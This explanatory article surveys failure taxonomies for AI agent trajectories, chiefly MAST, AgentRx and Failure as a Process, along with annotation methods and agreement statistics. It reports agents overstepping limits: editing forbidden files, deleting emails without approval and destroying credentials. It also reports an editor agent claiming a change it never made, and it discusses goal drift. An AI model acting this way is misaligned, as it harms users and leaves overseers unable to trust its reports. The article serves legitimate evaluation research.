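# Failure taxonomies for AI agent trajectories: separating task derailment from execution errors

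## Agent trajectories, failure labels and measures of agreement

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Most actions are tool calls, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its initial prompt, the conversation so far and its ability to act on an environment. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange messages; one might write code while another reviews it. A trajectory, which many papers call a "trace", is the full record of one run: instructions, messages, the model's stated reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Trajectories run to dozens or even hundreds of steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026),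 and those that Cemri and colleagues used to build their taxonomy averaged over 15,000 lines of text.

Benchmarks usually reduce all of this to pass or fail. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that a model scoring 75% has failed a quarter of its runs, but the score doesn't show whether those failures were random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. It is also hard to find where a run went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a conventional program throws an exception where it breaks, whereas an agent can make a bad decision early on whose effects become visible only many steps later.

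Passing runs can also be misleading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an earlier analysis, AgentLens, which found that many passing runs succeed through brittle trial and error. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that capability benchmarks check only the assigned task, so an agent can pass one in full even if it destroys the only copy of a set of production credentials while tidying a directory.

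A failure taxonomy is meant to recover information that the score leaves out. It lists named failure modes with definitions, and an annotator reads the trajectory and marks the modes that are present. The best-known taxonomy for multi-agent systems is MAST, a 14-mode scheme by Cemri and colleagues.

### One edit, four explanations

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding bug in the invoices and to edit only the billing directory. At step 140, the agent edits a shared library that other parts of the codebase import. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) motivates its experiments with a similar case, in which a coding agent keeps to its permitted files at first and later expands into forbidden directories.

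The edit is easy to detect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the repository before and after a run and flags any run in which the agent modified an existing file without being asked to. The same flag could have four different explanations. The agent may have ignored the restriction from the start, drifted into a refactoring that nobody asked for, lost the restriction from its context, or passed a wrong path to a tool. Do and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because running code can alter text files as a side effect. They inspected those cases by hand to determine whether the agent had meant to change anything.

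*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how common each explanation is. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer pushed back against the agent, and used a language model to label the form and cause of the 16,118 episodes that passed their checks. Violation of a developer's constraint appeared in 38.33% of episodes, self-initiated overreach in 10.20%, and operational errors, a category that includes wrong paths, in 2.87%. Loss of earlier context was a cause in 4.30%.

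These are weak priors for step 140 because they count only what developers complained about in the chat, and because "constraint violation" describes what can be seen in an episode, which would look the same under all four explanations.

If the agent disregarded the restriction from the start, signs of this should appear early. This explanation becomes much more plausible if the restriction was in the agent's context throughout and its first plan already listed the shared library among the files to change, or it edited another forbidden file at step 12. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of constraint violations to failure to follow a clearly received instruction, but their codebook marks that cause as residual, so it may include a mixture of causes. An annotator also cannot see whether the model considered the restriction and overrode it or never used it. The model's stated reasoning helps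 only to the extent that it is faithful, and Arike and colleagues measured their agents' actions partly because models may not report their own goals faithfully.

A slide into refactoring, by contrast, happens gradually. The agent fixes the bug at step 60, remarks on duplicated rounding code at step 90, proposes a common helper function at step 120 and puts it into the shared library at step 140. Each step follows from the one before, but the tests for the original bug passed long ago. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes refactoring as a change without a natural stopping point, so this slide is unsurprising. Qu and colleagues treat such actions as a problem of authorization rather than capability, because the edit may be competent and even reasonable given the goal, but nobody authorized it. Labeling is hard when the source of the bug is in the shared library. The edit then serves the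 task but breaks its constraint, and an annotator who has the trajectory but not the repository may be unable to tell whether the edit was necessary.

The annotator can more easily check whether the restriction had dropped out of context, provided the log is complete. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a long run approaches the limit, the software around the model typically asks for a summary of the work so far, discards the older material and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. The annotator can open the last summary before step 140 and look for the billing restriction.

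After compaction, a user's constraint could well be missing from the agent's context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions, each with at least one compaction, and checked which survived into the next summary. The summaries dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions ("don't touch X"), compared with 6.2% of feature requirements. Their explanation is that an agent can recover what it is building from its own files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

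A line missing from the summary still doesn't prove that its absence caused the edit. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 after it. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the constraint, which is good evidence that losing context can cause a breach. But the summaries omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and in 47 of those the agent deleted nothing. The agent also still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the first message after compaction restated the constraint.

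A mismatch between what the agent wrote and what it did suggests that a wrong path was a slip. For example, the agent may say it will edit the rounding function in the billing directory, then call the tool on a file of the same name in the shared library. The case is stronger if the agent expresses surprise at the next test result and reverts the edit. Tool feedback often exposes such slips. In Tang and colleagues' data, agents corrected without prompting 20.21% of the operational errors whose resolution was visible, compared with 2.99% of all resolved episodes. If the agent doesn't comment on the edit before or after making it, a slip and a deliberate edit can look identical.

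The accurate label for a failure's cause is often "unknown". Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 26.85% of episodes. The failure-analysis prompt in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) requires the model to separate confirmed errors from uncertain or inferred causes, and to cite a specific file and field for each claim. At step 140, the edit is confirmed, but the reason for it is usually inferred.

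The reason matters because different causes need different remedies. A wrong path is an execution error, a mistake made while still pursuing the assigned task, as is a misread tool result or a faulty inference. Better skill or better tools should reduce such errors, and a file editor that rejects paths outside the billing directory would have stopped this one whatever its cause. If compaction removed the restriction, the summarizer needs repair. Wang and colleagues stored constraints separately and appended them to the summary, which raised retention above 90% in their controlled tests.

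If an agent has replaced its assigned objective with another, greater skill would only make it better at the wrong task. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues treat it as a safety concern partly because of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. A refactoring that began as a way to fix the bug and continued after the bug was fixed would be similar, though very mild, and one edit does not establish a tendency. Arike and colleagues also define drift by behaviour alone, so their definition does not by itself distinguish an agent that lost an instruction from one that still had it and acted against it.

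### How annotators label a trajectory

Labelling starts with a codebook, a set of definitions precise enough that two people who read the same trajectory should give it the same labels. Three MAST definitions bear on the billing case. "Disobeying the task specification" means breaking a stated constraint or requirement. "Task derailment" means moving away from the intended objective or focus of the task. "Loss of conversation history" means acting as if recent context did not exist and returning to an earlier state. Taken literally, the edit at step 140 disobeys the task specification under all four explanations, because the restriction was stated and the agent broke it. Any further label depends on what the annotator thinks led the agent to make the edit. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar surface behaviours can stem from different root causes.

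The coding rule determines whether a run can receive another label. Multi-label coding marks every failure mode that is present, so an annotator who sees an agent slide into refactoring could mark both disobedience and derailment. Single-label coding allows only one primary failure mode per run. For example, the judge prompt in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) requires exactly one of three error types, based on the root cause or the most fatal error. This keeps totals simple, but it forces annotators to make a causal judgement in the very cases where the evidence for one is weak. Two annotators who saw the same two problems will disagree if they rank them differently.

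Percentages from the two kinds of coding are not comparable, and multi-label studies also differ in their denominators. Tang and colleagues report shares of episodes, and their symptom shares add up to about 131%, or roughly 1.3 labels per episode. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reports shares of labels. A failed run with two labels counts once in each category, and the shares add up to 100%. Calculated this way, Tang and colleagues' 38.33% for constraint violations would be about 29% for the same episodes.

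Schemes also differ in how much of a trajectory each label covers. MAST labels apply to the whole run, so "task derailment: present" does not show where the derailment happened. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marks one critical failure step and its category in each of 170 failed trajectories. Labels can also cover spans of several steps. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), reviewers labelled episodes within 500 failed trajectories and recorded a quoted excerpt and step location for each label. They did not name an episode as the cause of failure if the agent had recovered from it. Span labels suit gradual derailment better than step labels do, because there may be no single step that looks wrong.

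Step labels commonly mark the decisive error step, the earliest step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the billing case, that might be step 140, the compaction at step 95 that deleted the restriction, or the plan at step 3. Annotators can easily choose a step that is too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 95 failed runs in full and placed the point where the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection with human step labels, the fault entered before the step labeled decisive.

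### Measuring agreement

If two annotators label the same trajectories independently, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which they match. The trouble is that some matches would occur even if both guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 trajectories for task derailment and each marks it present in 50. If their marks were unrelated, they would both mark it present in about 25 cases and absent in about 25, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80 trajectories, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa measures whether a label is reproducible, but annotators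 can agree on a wrong label, for example when both mistake a wrong path for a deliberate refactoring.

Not every study reports kappa. Tang and colleagues give plain percentages because kappa can be low when some labels are rare, even if annotators mostly agree. Two of their researchers labelled the same 100 episodes and matched exactly on the form of the problem in 79% of them, but on its cause in only 65%. The billing case would lead us to expect roughly this gap, since the record contains the edit but little of the reason for it.

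Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two annotators, missing labels, and graded scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

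## The MAST taxonomy and how it was built from traces

Categories have to be defined before kappa can measure whether two people apply them in the same way. Cemri and colleagues defined the categories in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by reading about 150 trajectories and naming what went wrong in them. They used grounded theory, a qualitative research method that Glaser and Strauss set out in 1967, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis.

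### From 150 trajectories to 14 failure modes

Cemri and colleagues first chose five frameworks that differed from one another. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. In HyperAgent, a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify, and the researchers gave each app its own agent under a common supervisor. They used AG2, a general toolkit for connecting agents, for maths word problems. They collected at least 30 trajectories from each framework, on tasks it was meant to handle rather than artificially hard ones.

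Six expert annotators then used open coding, a method from grounded theory. They marked passages in a trajectory, gave each a short descriptive label and wrote notes. They compared each new label with the existing ones, a step known as constant comparison. For example, an annotator who had noted "searches for the same class again" and later saw an agent reinstall a package it already had might merge the two into "step repetition". The annotators stopped when further trajectories yielded no new insights. They grouped the labels into failure modes and the modes into three categories. Three annotators then tested the definitions on small batches of trajectories and revised them.

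The workflow diagram in the first published version, from March 2025, shows what looks like an earlier draft of the taxonomy, with 15 modes instead of 14. One of them, "inefficient sequential execution", has no counterpart in the final list, which fits Cemri and colleagues' later remark that they deliberately removed measures of efficiency. Another, "disruptive backtracking", seems by elimination to have become "loss of conversation history". If so, they replaced a name for something annotators could see with a name for a cause annotators would have to infer.

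The method has an advantage for studying drift because annotators added the derailment category after repeatedly seeing behavior that seemed to need it, rather than setting out to find it. But the stopping rule shows only that more trajectories of the same kind revealed nothing new. Most of the tasks were small programs, bug fixes and school-level maths, so they were unlikely to reveal a kind of drift that takes a day of autonomous work to develop.

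Cemri and colleagues report that each annotator spent over 20 hours on the annotation. If six people spent 20 hours each and divided 150 trajectories without overlap, they had 48 minutes per trajectory. At an average of 15,000 lines per trajectory, they would have read about 300 lines a minute. The true pace may have been slower, since 20 hours is a minimum and much of any log is boilerplate. Still, the annotators probably skimmed, and a reader who skims is more likely to miss a gradual change of direction than a crash or a loop.

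### MAST-Data and the 14 definitions

By October 2025 the project had grown into MAST-Data, which contains 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks. The two additions, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. A language-model judge assigned almost all of the labels. Even if MAST-Data includes all 150 trajectories that the experts read, those make up only about 9% of it. The failure shares are therefore mostly the model's estimates, and the experts' work went mainly into the definitions.

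The table below gives shortened definitions. The shares come from an intermediate version of the paper, which covered just over 200 trajectories.

| Code and failure mode | Definition | Share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **System design** | | **41.77%** |
| FM-1.1 Disobeying the task specification | Breaking a stated constraint or requirement of the task | 10.98% |
| FM-1.2 Disobeying the role specification | Departing from the duties or limits of an assigned role, for example by acting as another agent | 0.50% |
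| FM-1.3 Step repetition | Needlessly redoing steps that are already complete | 17.14% |
| FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | Acting as if recent context did not exist and returning to an earlier state | 3.33% |
| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Failing to recognise when the interaction should end | 9.82% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **36.94%** |
| FM-2.1 Conversation reset | Restarting a dialogue without good reason, possibly losing context and progress | 2.33% |
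| FM-2.2 Failing to ask for clarification | Not requesting more information when the data are unclear or incomplete | 11.65% |
| FM-2.3 Task derailment | Moving away from the intended objective or focus of the task | 7.15% |
| FM-2.4 Information withholding | Not passing on information that could affect another agent's decisions | 1.66% |
| FM-2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | Disregarding what another agent contributed or recommended | 0.17% |
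| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Acting in a way that does not match the agent's own reasoning | 13.98% |
| **Task verification** | | **21.30%** |
| FM-3.1 Premature termination | Stopping before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives | 7.82% |
| FM-3.2 No or incomplete verification | Leaving out some or all of the checks on the result | 6.82% |
| FM-3.3 Incorrect verification | Checking the result, but inadequately | 6.66% |

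The 14 shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of labels and not of runs.

Derailment's share of failure labels can differ greatly from the share of runs it affects. In a separate analysis, Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on two open-weight models and counted the failure modes in 400 trajectories, apparently 100 for each pairing of framework and model. With CodeLlama-7b, a small and by then old model, the ChatDev trajectories received 801 labels. Derailment accounted for 76 of these, which is 9.5% of the labels but about 76% of the runs. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it accounted for 3.1% of labels and about 9% of runs. Derailment was thus about eight times as common with the weaker model when measured by runs, but only about three times as common when measured by labels, because the weaker model also had more failures of other kinds.

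The AG2 trajectories with GPT-4o give a rough idea of what MAST's shares mean per run. They average between 2.2 and 3.1 failures each, depending on the benchmark. If that rate held for all of MAST-Data, which is far from certain, the October share of 7.4% for derailment would mean that it occurs in roughly one run in five.

### Disobedience, derailment and lost history

In October, disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of labels. In a typical case, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation such as "Qd4", and it produced one that takes pairs of coordinates. This is disobedience without derailment, because the agents broke a stated requirement but kept building a chess game.

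The code covers a wide range of causes. In the later version, Cemri and colleagues list four: a poor division of roles and phases in the system, a poor prompt from the user, a model that cannot understand the instruction, and a model that understands it but fails to follow it. Only the last is close to the drift people worry about, and even that includes simple lapses.

Task derailment made up 7.4% of failures. Both published examples are maths word problems in AG2. One problem states that Courtney said a concert audience was 48 and asks what size she reported. The agent instead calculated how much she had overstated the true figure and answered 8. In the other, John buys three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each, and the question is how much he spent. The agent correctly calculated $4,500, but then subtracted it from his $10,000 and gave $5,500 as its final answer.

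The Courtney case could just as well be an execution error, since an agent that misreads a question will answer a different one. John's case is better evidence of derailment because the agent had already solved the assigned problem when it moved on to another. Both cases happen within a few messages. Cemri and colleagues mention "gradual derailment from the initial task" in describing the whole category, but the definition of FM-2.3 doesn't require the derailment to be gradual, so an annotator can apply it to a single bad turn.

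Loss of conversation history made up 2.8% of labels. In the published example, a HyperAgent agent was testing a fix to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, with sample code that needed the lightgbm package. The package wasn't installed, so the agent swapped in a model from scikit-learn. It then reinstalled scikit-learn to fix another error. Afterward, it told the planner that lightgbm needed to be installed, as though it had never made the swap.

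That looks like forgetting, but the same report mentions the reinstallation, which came after the swap, so the agent had evidently kept some of its recent context. Either the software had cut out an earlier part of the conversation, or the agent still had the swap in its context and failed to use it. The definition begins with "unexpected context truncation". To confirm truncation, an annotator would have to see the exact text that the model received at that step, which a log of the messages between agents may not contain.

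Conversation reset, which makes up 2.2% of labels, is hard to distinguish from lost history. The example is another HyperAgent run, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. The planner produced its opening analysis twice, word for word, and the agent that searches the code repeated its own first plan in the same way. The annotators recorded a conversation reset, step repetition and disobedience of the role specification. It isn't obvious why they left out lost history, since an agent that starts again from its first message has also returned to an earlier state. A reader who wants to know how often agents lose track of the conversation can reasonably add the two modes together, which gives about 5% of labels.

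The last of these modes, reasoning-action mismatch, is the most frequent of the five at 13.2%. The published example is an incomplete handoff between agents, though the name might suggest agents that hide their intentions. While working on a bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, HyperAgent's search agent diagnosed the cause and drafted a fix. It then sent the planner only the file name, the function and an excerpt of the code, and the planner began looking for a fix that the search agent had already drafted.

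In another HyperAgent run, the search agent also worked out a possible fix and failed to pass it on, but the annotators labelled this "information withholding" and "disobeying the role specification". The two runs share no published labels, even though the behaviour is nearly the same. The mismatch code, FM-2.6, would also fit the wrong-path slip in the billing case. It therefore covers at least some execution errors, and its high share is not evidence of concealment.

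### Where derailment sits in the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues sort the failure modes by where they think the root cause usually lies. They put disobeying the specification and losing conversation history in the first category, system design, because they think these failures appear during a run but result from earlier choices, such as how the developers wrote the prompts or managed the agents' memory. They put derailment in the second category, inter-agent misalignment.

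In MAST, "misalignment" means that agents coordinate badly, for example because one doesn't share what it knows or doesn't ask when it should. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A report that 37% of an agent system's failures were "misalignment failures" under MAST would not be evidence that the system had unintended goals.

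The placement of derailment is questionable even as a claim about coordination. In both maths examples, the other party was a proxy that posed the problem and returned the code's output. The assistant went off task within its own messages, which a single agent working alone could also have done.

The categories are based on the argument that a badly designed organisation can fail even when its members are capable, and that better models alone will therefore not fix multi-agent systems. Some evidence supports this. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but considerably more verification failures. Changes to ChatDev's prompts and structure also raised its success rate without a change of model.

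The 400 open-weight trajectories are rather strong evidence against explaining these failures mainly by system design. The frameworks stayed the same while the model changed from CodeLlama to Qwen. In ChatDev, the count for lost history fell from 46 to 1 and for disobeying the specification from 76 to 35. In MetaGPT, disobedience fell from 94 to 12 and derailment from 57 to 0. If a better model removes most of a failure, system design is at best half of the explanation. These counts are also a reason to be cautious about interpreting derailment as a change of goal. A 7-billion-parameter model that derails in three runs out of four is more likely to lack the ability to do the task than to have adopted a different goal.

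### Tool errors and reasoning errors without a code

MAST has no code for a wrong tool call, a misread tool result or a faulty inference. In the March version, Cemri and colleagues say they excluded common language-model failures, such as repeated text, because these can occur in a single model call and so are not specific to multi-agent systems. They did not apply this test evenly, since a single model can also ignore a constraint or answer the wrong question.

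Errors of this kind still occur in the trajectories, and several of the published examples show where they end up:

- An AppWorld agent used a Spotify password where the app required an access token, which is a wrong argument to a tool. The label is "failing to ask for clarification".
- An AG2 agent read "20 fish" as a cost of $20 and added it to a shopping bill. The label is "no or incomplete verification".
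- Another AG2 agent had to find a missing quiz score from a list of eight and a mean of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, where the correct answer is 60. The label is again "no or incomplete verification".
- A HyperAgent editor reported a change to a file that it had never made. The label is "premature termination".

These labels record which safeguard was missing and leave out the mistake itself. Someone who counted them to find out whether an AG2 system was bad at arithmetic would conclude that its problem was checking. Each label is still defensible, because a check would have caught the score of 130, and the job whose edit was never made did end too early.

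MAST defines derailment, withholding information and stopping early separately, so an annotator can distinguish derailment from the other two. It has no separate category for an agent that misread the question, so some misreadings will be labeled as derailment (FM-2.3), as Courtney's concert probably was. It is unknown how many of the 7.4% are misreadings. An annotator could resolve much of this uncertainty by checking whether each agent still appeared to be trying to solve the assigned problem when it went wrong.

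### ChatDev's Wordle program

Wordle is a puzzle where players guess a hidden five-letter word that changes every day. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of the game with a daily word. Its program picked words from a small, fixed list. The researchers then made the prompt more explicit, ruling out a fixed word bank and asking for a new random word each day. ChatDev again produced a program with a fixed list, and this one also accepted invalid input.

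They present this as a failure to follow the specification (FM-1.1). That is clearly right for the second prompt, because the user forbade a fixed list and the program had one. It is debatable for the first, because the original Wordle also drew its daily answers from a fixed list. A short list makes for a poor game but doesn't plainly break the request. An annotator might prefer FM-2.2, failing to ask for clarification, because "standard" and "daily" left the matter open and no agent raised it.

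Other codes depend on what happened during the run. ChatDev has phases for review and testing, and the faulty program got through them, so one of the two verification codes should apply. The March version describes a similar, possibly identical, run in which the programmer agent went through seven rounds of discussion with other roles and never updated its initial code. The finished game had five simple words. Seven rounds without a change suggest step repetition, and if a reviewer asked for more words, the programmer also ignored another agent's input. Cemri and colleagues used this run in March to illustrate inter-agent misalignment, while the later version uses the Wordle example to illustrate the first category. Multi-label coding allows both, but the shift shows how much the choice of category depends on which part of a run the annotator looks at.

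Derailment is one of the few codes that don't fit, because the agents worked on a Wordle game throughout and produced a playable one. Lost history would fit only if an intermediate draft had dropped the fixed list and a later draft had restored it.

None of these codes covers what may be the simplest explanation, that the model lacked the necessary skill. A program without a stored list has to get its words elsewhere, presumably from an online source, and the model may not have known how to arrange that. Cemri and colleagues instead attribute the failure to how ChatDev interprets specifications, because a clearer prompt didn't help. The second attempt does make an ambiguous prompt less likely as the whole cause. But to separate ChatDev's design from the underlying model's abilities, they would have had to give the same prompt to the model alone, or put a different model into ChatDev.

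### Changes between March and October 2025

The March version was called MASFT and was based on 151 trajectories from five frameworks. The 14 modes and their definitions have stayed the same since then, but the dataset grew almost elevenfold by October and the category names changed. "Specification and system design failures" became "specification issues" in the intermediate version and "system design issues" in October, which moved the emphasis from the instructions to the system's developers. "Task verification and termination" became "task verification", although it still includes premature termination.

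| | March 2025 | Intermediate version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | 151 | just over 200 |
| Frameworks | 5 | 7 |
| Specification and system design | 37.17% | 41.77% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31.41% | 36.94% |
| Task verification | 31.41% | 21.30% |

The share of verification failures fell by ten percentage points after the researchers added only about 50 trajectories and two frameworks. The mix of systems probably explains much of this drop, because the frameworks fail in quite different ways. For instance, AppWorld stood out for premature termination and OpenManus for repeated steps. Any overall share is an average across the systems the researchers included, weighted by the number of trajectories from each.

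Between the intermediate version and October, by contrast, the shares changed little, even though the dataset grew about eightfold. Disobeying the specification went from 10.98% to 11.8%, derailment from 7.15% to 7.4%, lost history from 3.33% to 2.8%, conversation reset from 2.33% to 2.2% and reasoning-action mismatch from 13.98% to 13.2%. The shares may be robust, or a language-model judge using the same definitions may tend to assign labels in similar proportions whatever it reads. It isn't possible to tell which from the shares alone.

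### MAST on newer models

The agents in MAST-Data ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, so its breakdown of failures describes an earlier generation of systems. In one comparison, GPT-4o had significantly fewer design and coordination failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while both had many verification failures. These results don't carry over to the models' successors, and the gap between CodeLlama and Qwen shows how quickly individual failure modes can become less common.

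MAST's definitions may last longer than its numbers. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) applied them to agents running on GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that is newer than GPT-4o but well short of the strongest models of 2026. Jang and Kim studied systems in which an algorithm chooses the agents' roles and connections to suit a training task, and tested what happens when such a system moves to a different subject. GPT-oss-120B, a larger model of the same family, assigned one or more MAST modes to each of 100 logs. Six modes that concern roles and connections, including role violations and step repetition, made up 59.1% of the errors.

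This profile is very different from that of MAST-Data, where disobeying the role specification was among the rarest failure modes, probably because of the set-up. An agent assigned the role of "legal text extractor" can hardly stay in that role and be useful when it receives a physics problem, and in one published case it started on the calculation.

In an experiment, So and colleagues also gave a system roles from another subject, and accuracy fell by 8.6 to 18.6 percentage points across the six test sets. Connections from another subject lowered accuracy by at most 5.4 points and raised it on one test set. Roles and connections had been grouped together in the label count as the main source of breakdown, but the experiment suggests that roles mattered far more.

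In one of So and colleagues' cases, an agent whose job was to combine the other agents' findings received a multiple-choice question about preventing a crime and answered "True". They list this under both "disobeying the task specification" and "task derailment". The first label clearly fits, because "True" was not among the options. The second is harder to justify. Systems tuned on true-or-false questions often could not produce any other kind of answer, so this agent was probably following a format built into its instructions. It answered the question it was given in the wrong form, but a reader who saw only the "task derailment" label would think it had switched to a different task.

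## Schemes that also label tool and reasoning errors

An annotator who has no code for a misread tool result will give it a different code, as happened with the Spotify password and the missing quiz score. Several taxonomies from 2026 have codes for such mistakes as well as for disregarding an instruction or pursuing the wrong goal, which should make it easier to distinguish an agent that left its task from one that did the task badly. How much this helps depends on which part of a run is labelled and whether the label describes a cause or a behaviour.

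### What gets a label

In AgentRx, Barke and colleagues give each failed run exactly one category. Their 170 runs include 39 from τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from retail customers; 42 from Flash, which works through troubleshooting guides for cloud incidents; and 44 from Magentic-One. They sampled the other 45 from MAST's trajectories and from Who&When. Annotators marked every point at which an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, then categorized the run by the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered. In the Magentic-One runs they marked 295 failures and kept 44, so the totals omit about 85% of the failures marked there.

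*Failure as a Process* also assigns one root cause per failed run, but on a larger scale. It covers 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by seven models in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each full trajectory and settled the labels. They labeled the error that decided the outcome separately from what the agent did afterwards.

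In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) label smaller units called spans. A span is a stretch of work with one local objective, such as checking a source or comparing candidates. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 research questions, which gave 2,790 trajectories, and divided each into spans. They marked each span as an error or not, and assigned each error span one of 18 faults, grouped into six families. Their benchmark, TELBench, contains 1,000 of these trajectories, with about 12 spans each. For comparison, they list TRAIL, a dataset for locating problems in agent runs that Patronus AI released in May 2025, at 148 traces.

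The most recent scheme, A2-Failures, covers agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) derives its 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. Each agent had its own container, files and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these runs are much closer to current systems than MAST's. Software did most of the tagging, and people verified the consequential tags. The paper makes claims about which failures occur but not about how often.

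Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, kept MAST's 14 modes unchanged and separately measured abandoned plans, repeated tool calls and failed tool calls. Their agents diagnosed faults in simulated cloud systems.

### The wrong goal and the wrong plan

AgentRx has the most explicit test for whether an agent has left its task. Two of its nine categories matter here:

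- **Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure** is for an agent that has the right goal and enough information but departs from the plan or policy. It includes skipped steps and also "over-execution", meaning unplanned or unnecessary actions.
- **Intent–Plan Misalignment** is for an agent that misunderstands what the user wants, and therefore pursues the wrong objective or breaks a key constraint.

An annotator chooses between the labels by answering a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's end goal matches the user's. If it does, an unrequested action counts as poor execution of the right task, however far it goes beyond the request.

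This test would probably separate the two maths problems that MAST's annotators labelled as derailment. The agent in Courtney's problem probably misread the question, which would be Intent–Plan Misalignment. The agent in John's problem had already found the right answer but then took an unnecessary step, which looks more like over-execution.

The test has a gap that matters for studying goal drift, though. It has no clear category for an agent that understands its goal and later replaces it with another. This doesn't count as an adherence failure, because the first question for that category requires the agent's goal to match the user's. It doesn't count as Intent–Plan Misalignment either, because that requires the mismatch to come from a misunderstanding. Taken literally, the checklist leaves only "inconclusive", an option for cases that fit none of the nine categories. An annotator would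 more likely stretch one of the two definitions, and readers couldn't tell from the totals.

The definitions are also less consistent than the checklist suggests. Barke and colleagues at one point describe Intent–Plan Misalignment as forming the wrong plan from the *correct* intent, which is nearly the opposite of misunderstanding the intent. In one published Magentic-One run, the lead agent repeatedly tried to get information by email. The annotators labeled this Intent–Plan Misalignment at least eight times, commenting that email was not a good strategy, but an agent that looks for the right information in a bad way is still doing its task.

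The adherence category has a similar problem. In another run, the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to download a PDF and search it, but the web-browsing agent could not do so. The annotators recorded an adherence failure, though they wrote "could not" in their comment. A reader who sees only the label would think the agent had disregarded an instruction.

With those reservations, the shares that Barke and colleagues give for each source work out as follows:

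| Critical failure | Runs out of 170 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 52 | 31% |
| Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure | 41 | 24% |
| Intent–Plan Misalignment | 13 | 8% |
| Invalid tool call | 1 | under 1% |

The remaining runs fall under invented information, incomplete requests, requests that no available tool could fulfil, blocks by safety policies or websites, and system failures. The 8% for Intent–Plan Misalignment doesn't corroborate the similar 7.4% for derailment in MAST, because the AgentRx figure is a share of runs and the MAST figure is a share of labels. The AgentRx category also includes misunderstood constraints and at least some bad strategies.

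### Schemes without a category for leaving the task

*Failure as a Process* has no code for derailment. When an agent ends up doing the wrong thing, the scheme assigns a code for the cause.

| Group | Root cause of the decisive error | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | False premise: acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect: ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
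| Epistemic | Output misreading: misinterprets a command's output or error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal: continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action: acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap: lacks knowledge of the domain or tool | 24.0% |
| Competence | Capability limitation: executes a reasonable strategy incorrectly | 8.8% |
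| Environment | External blocker | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | 0.6% |

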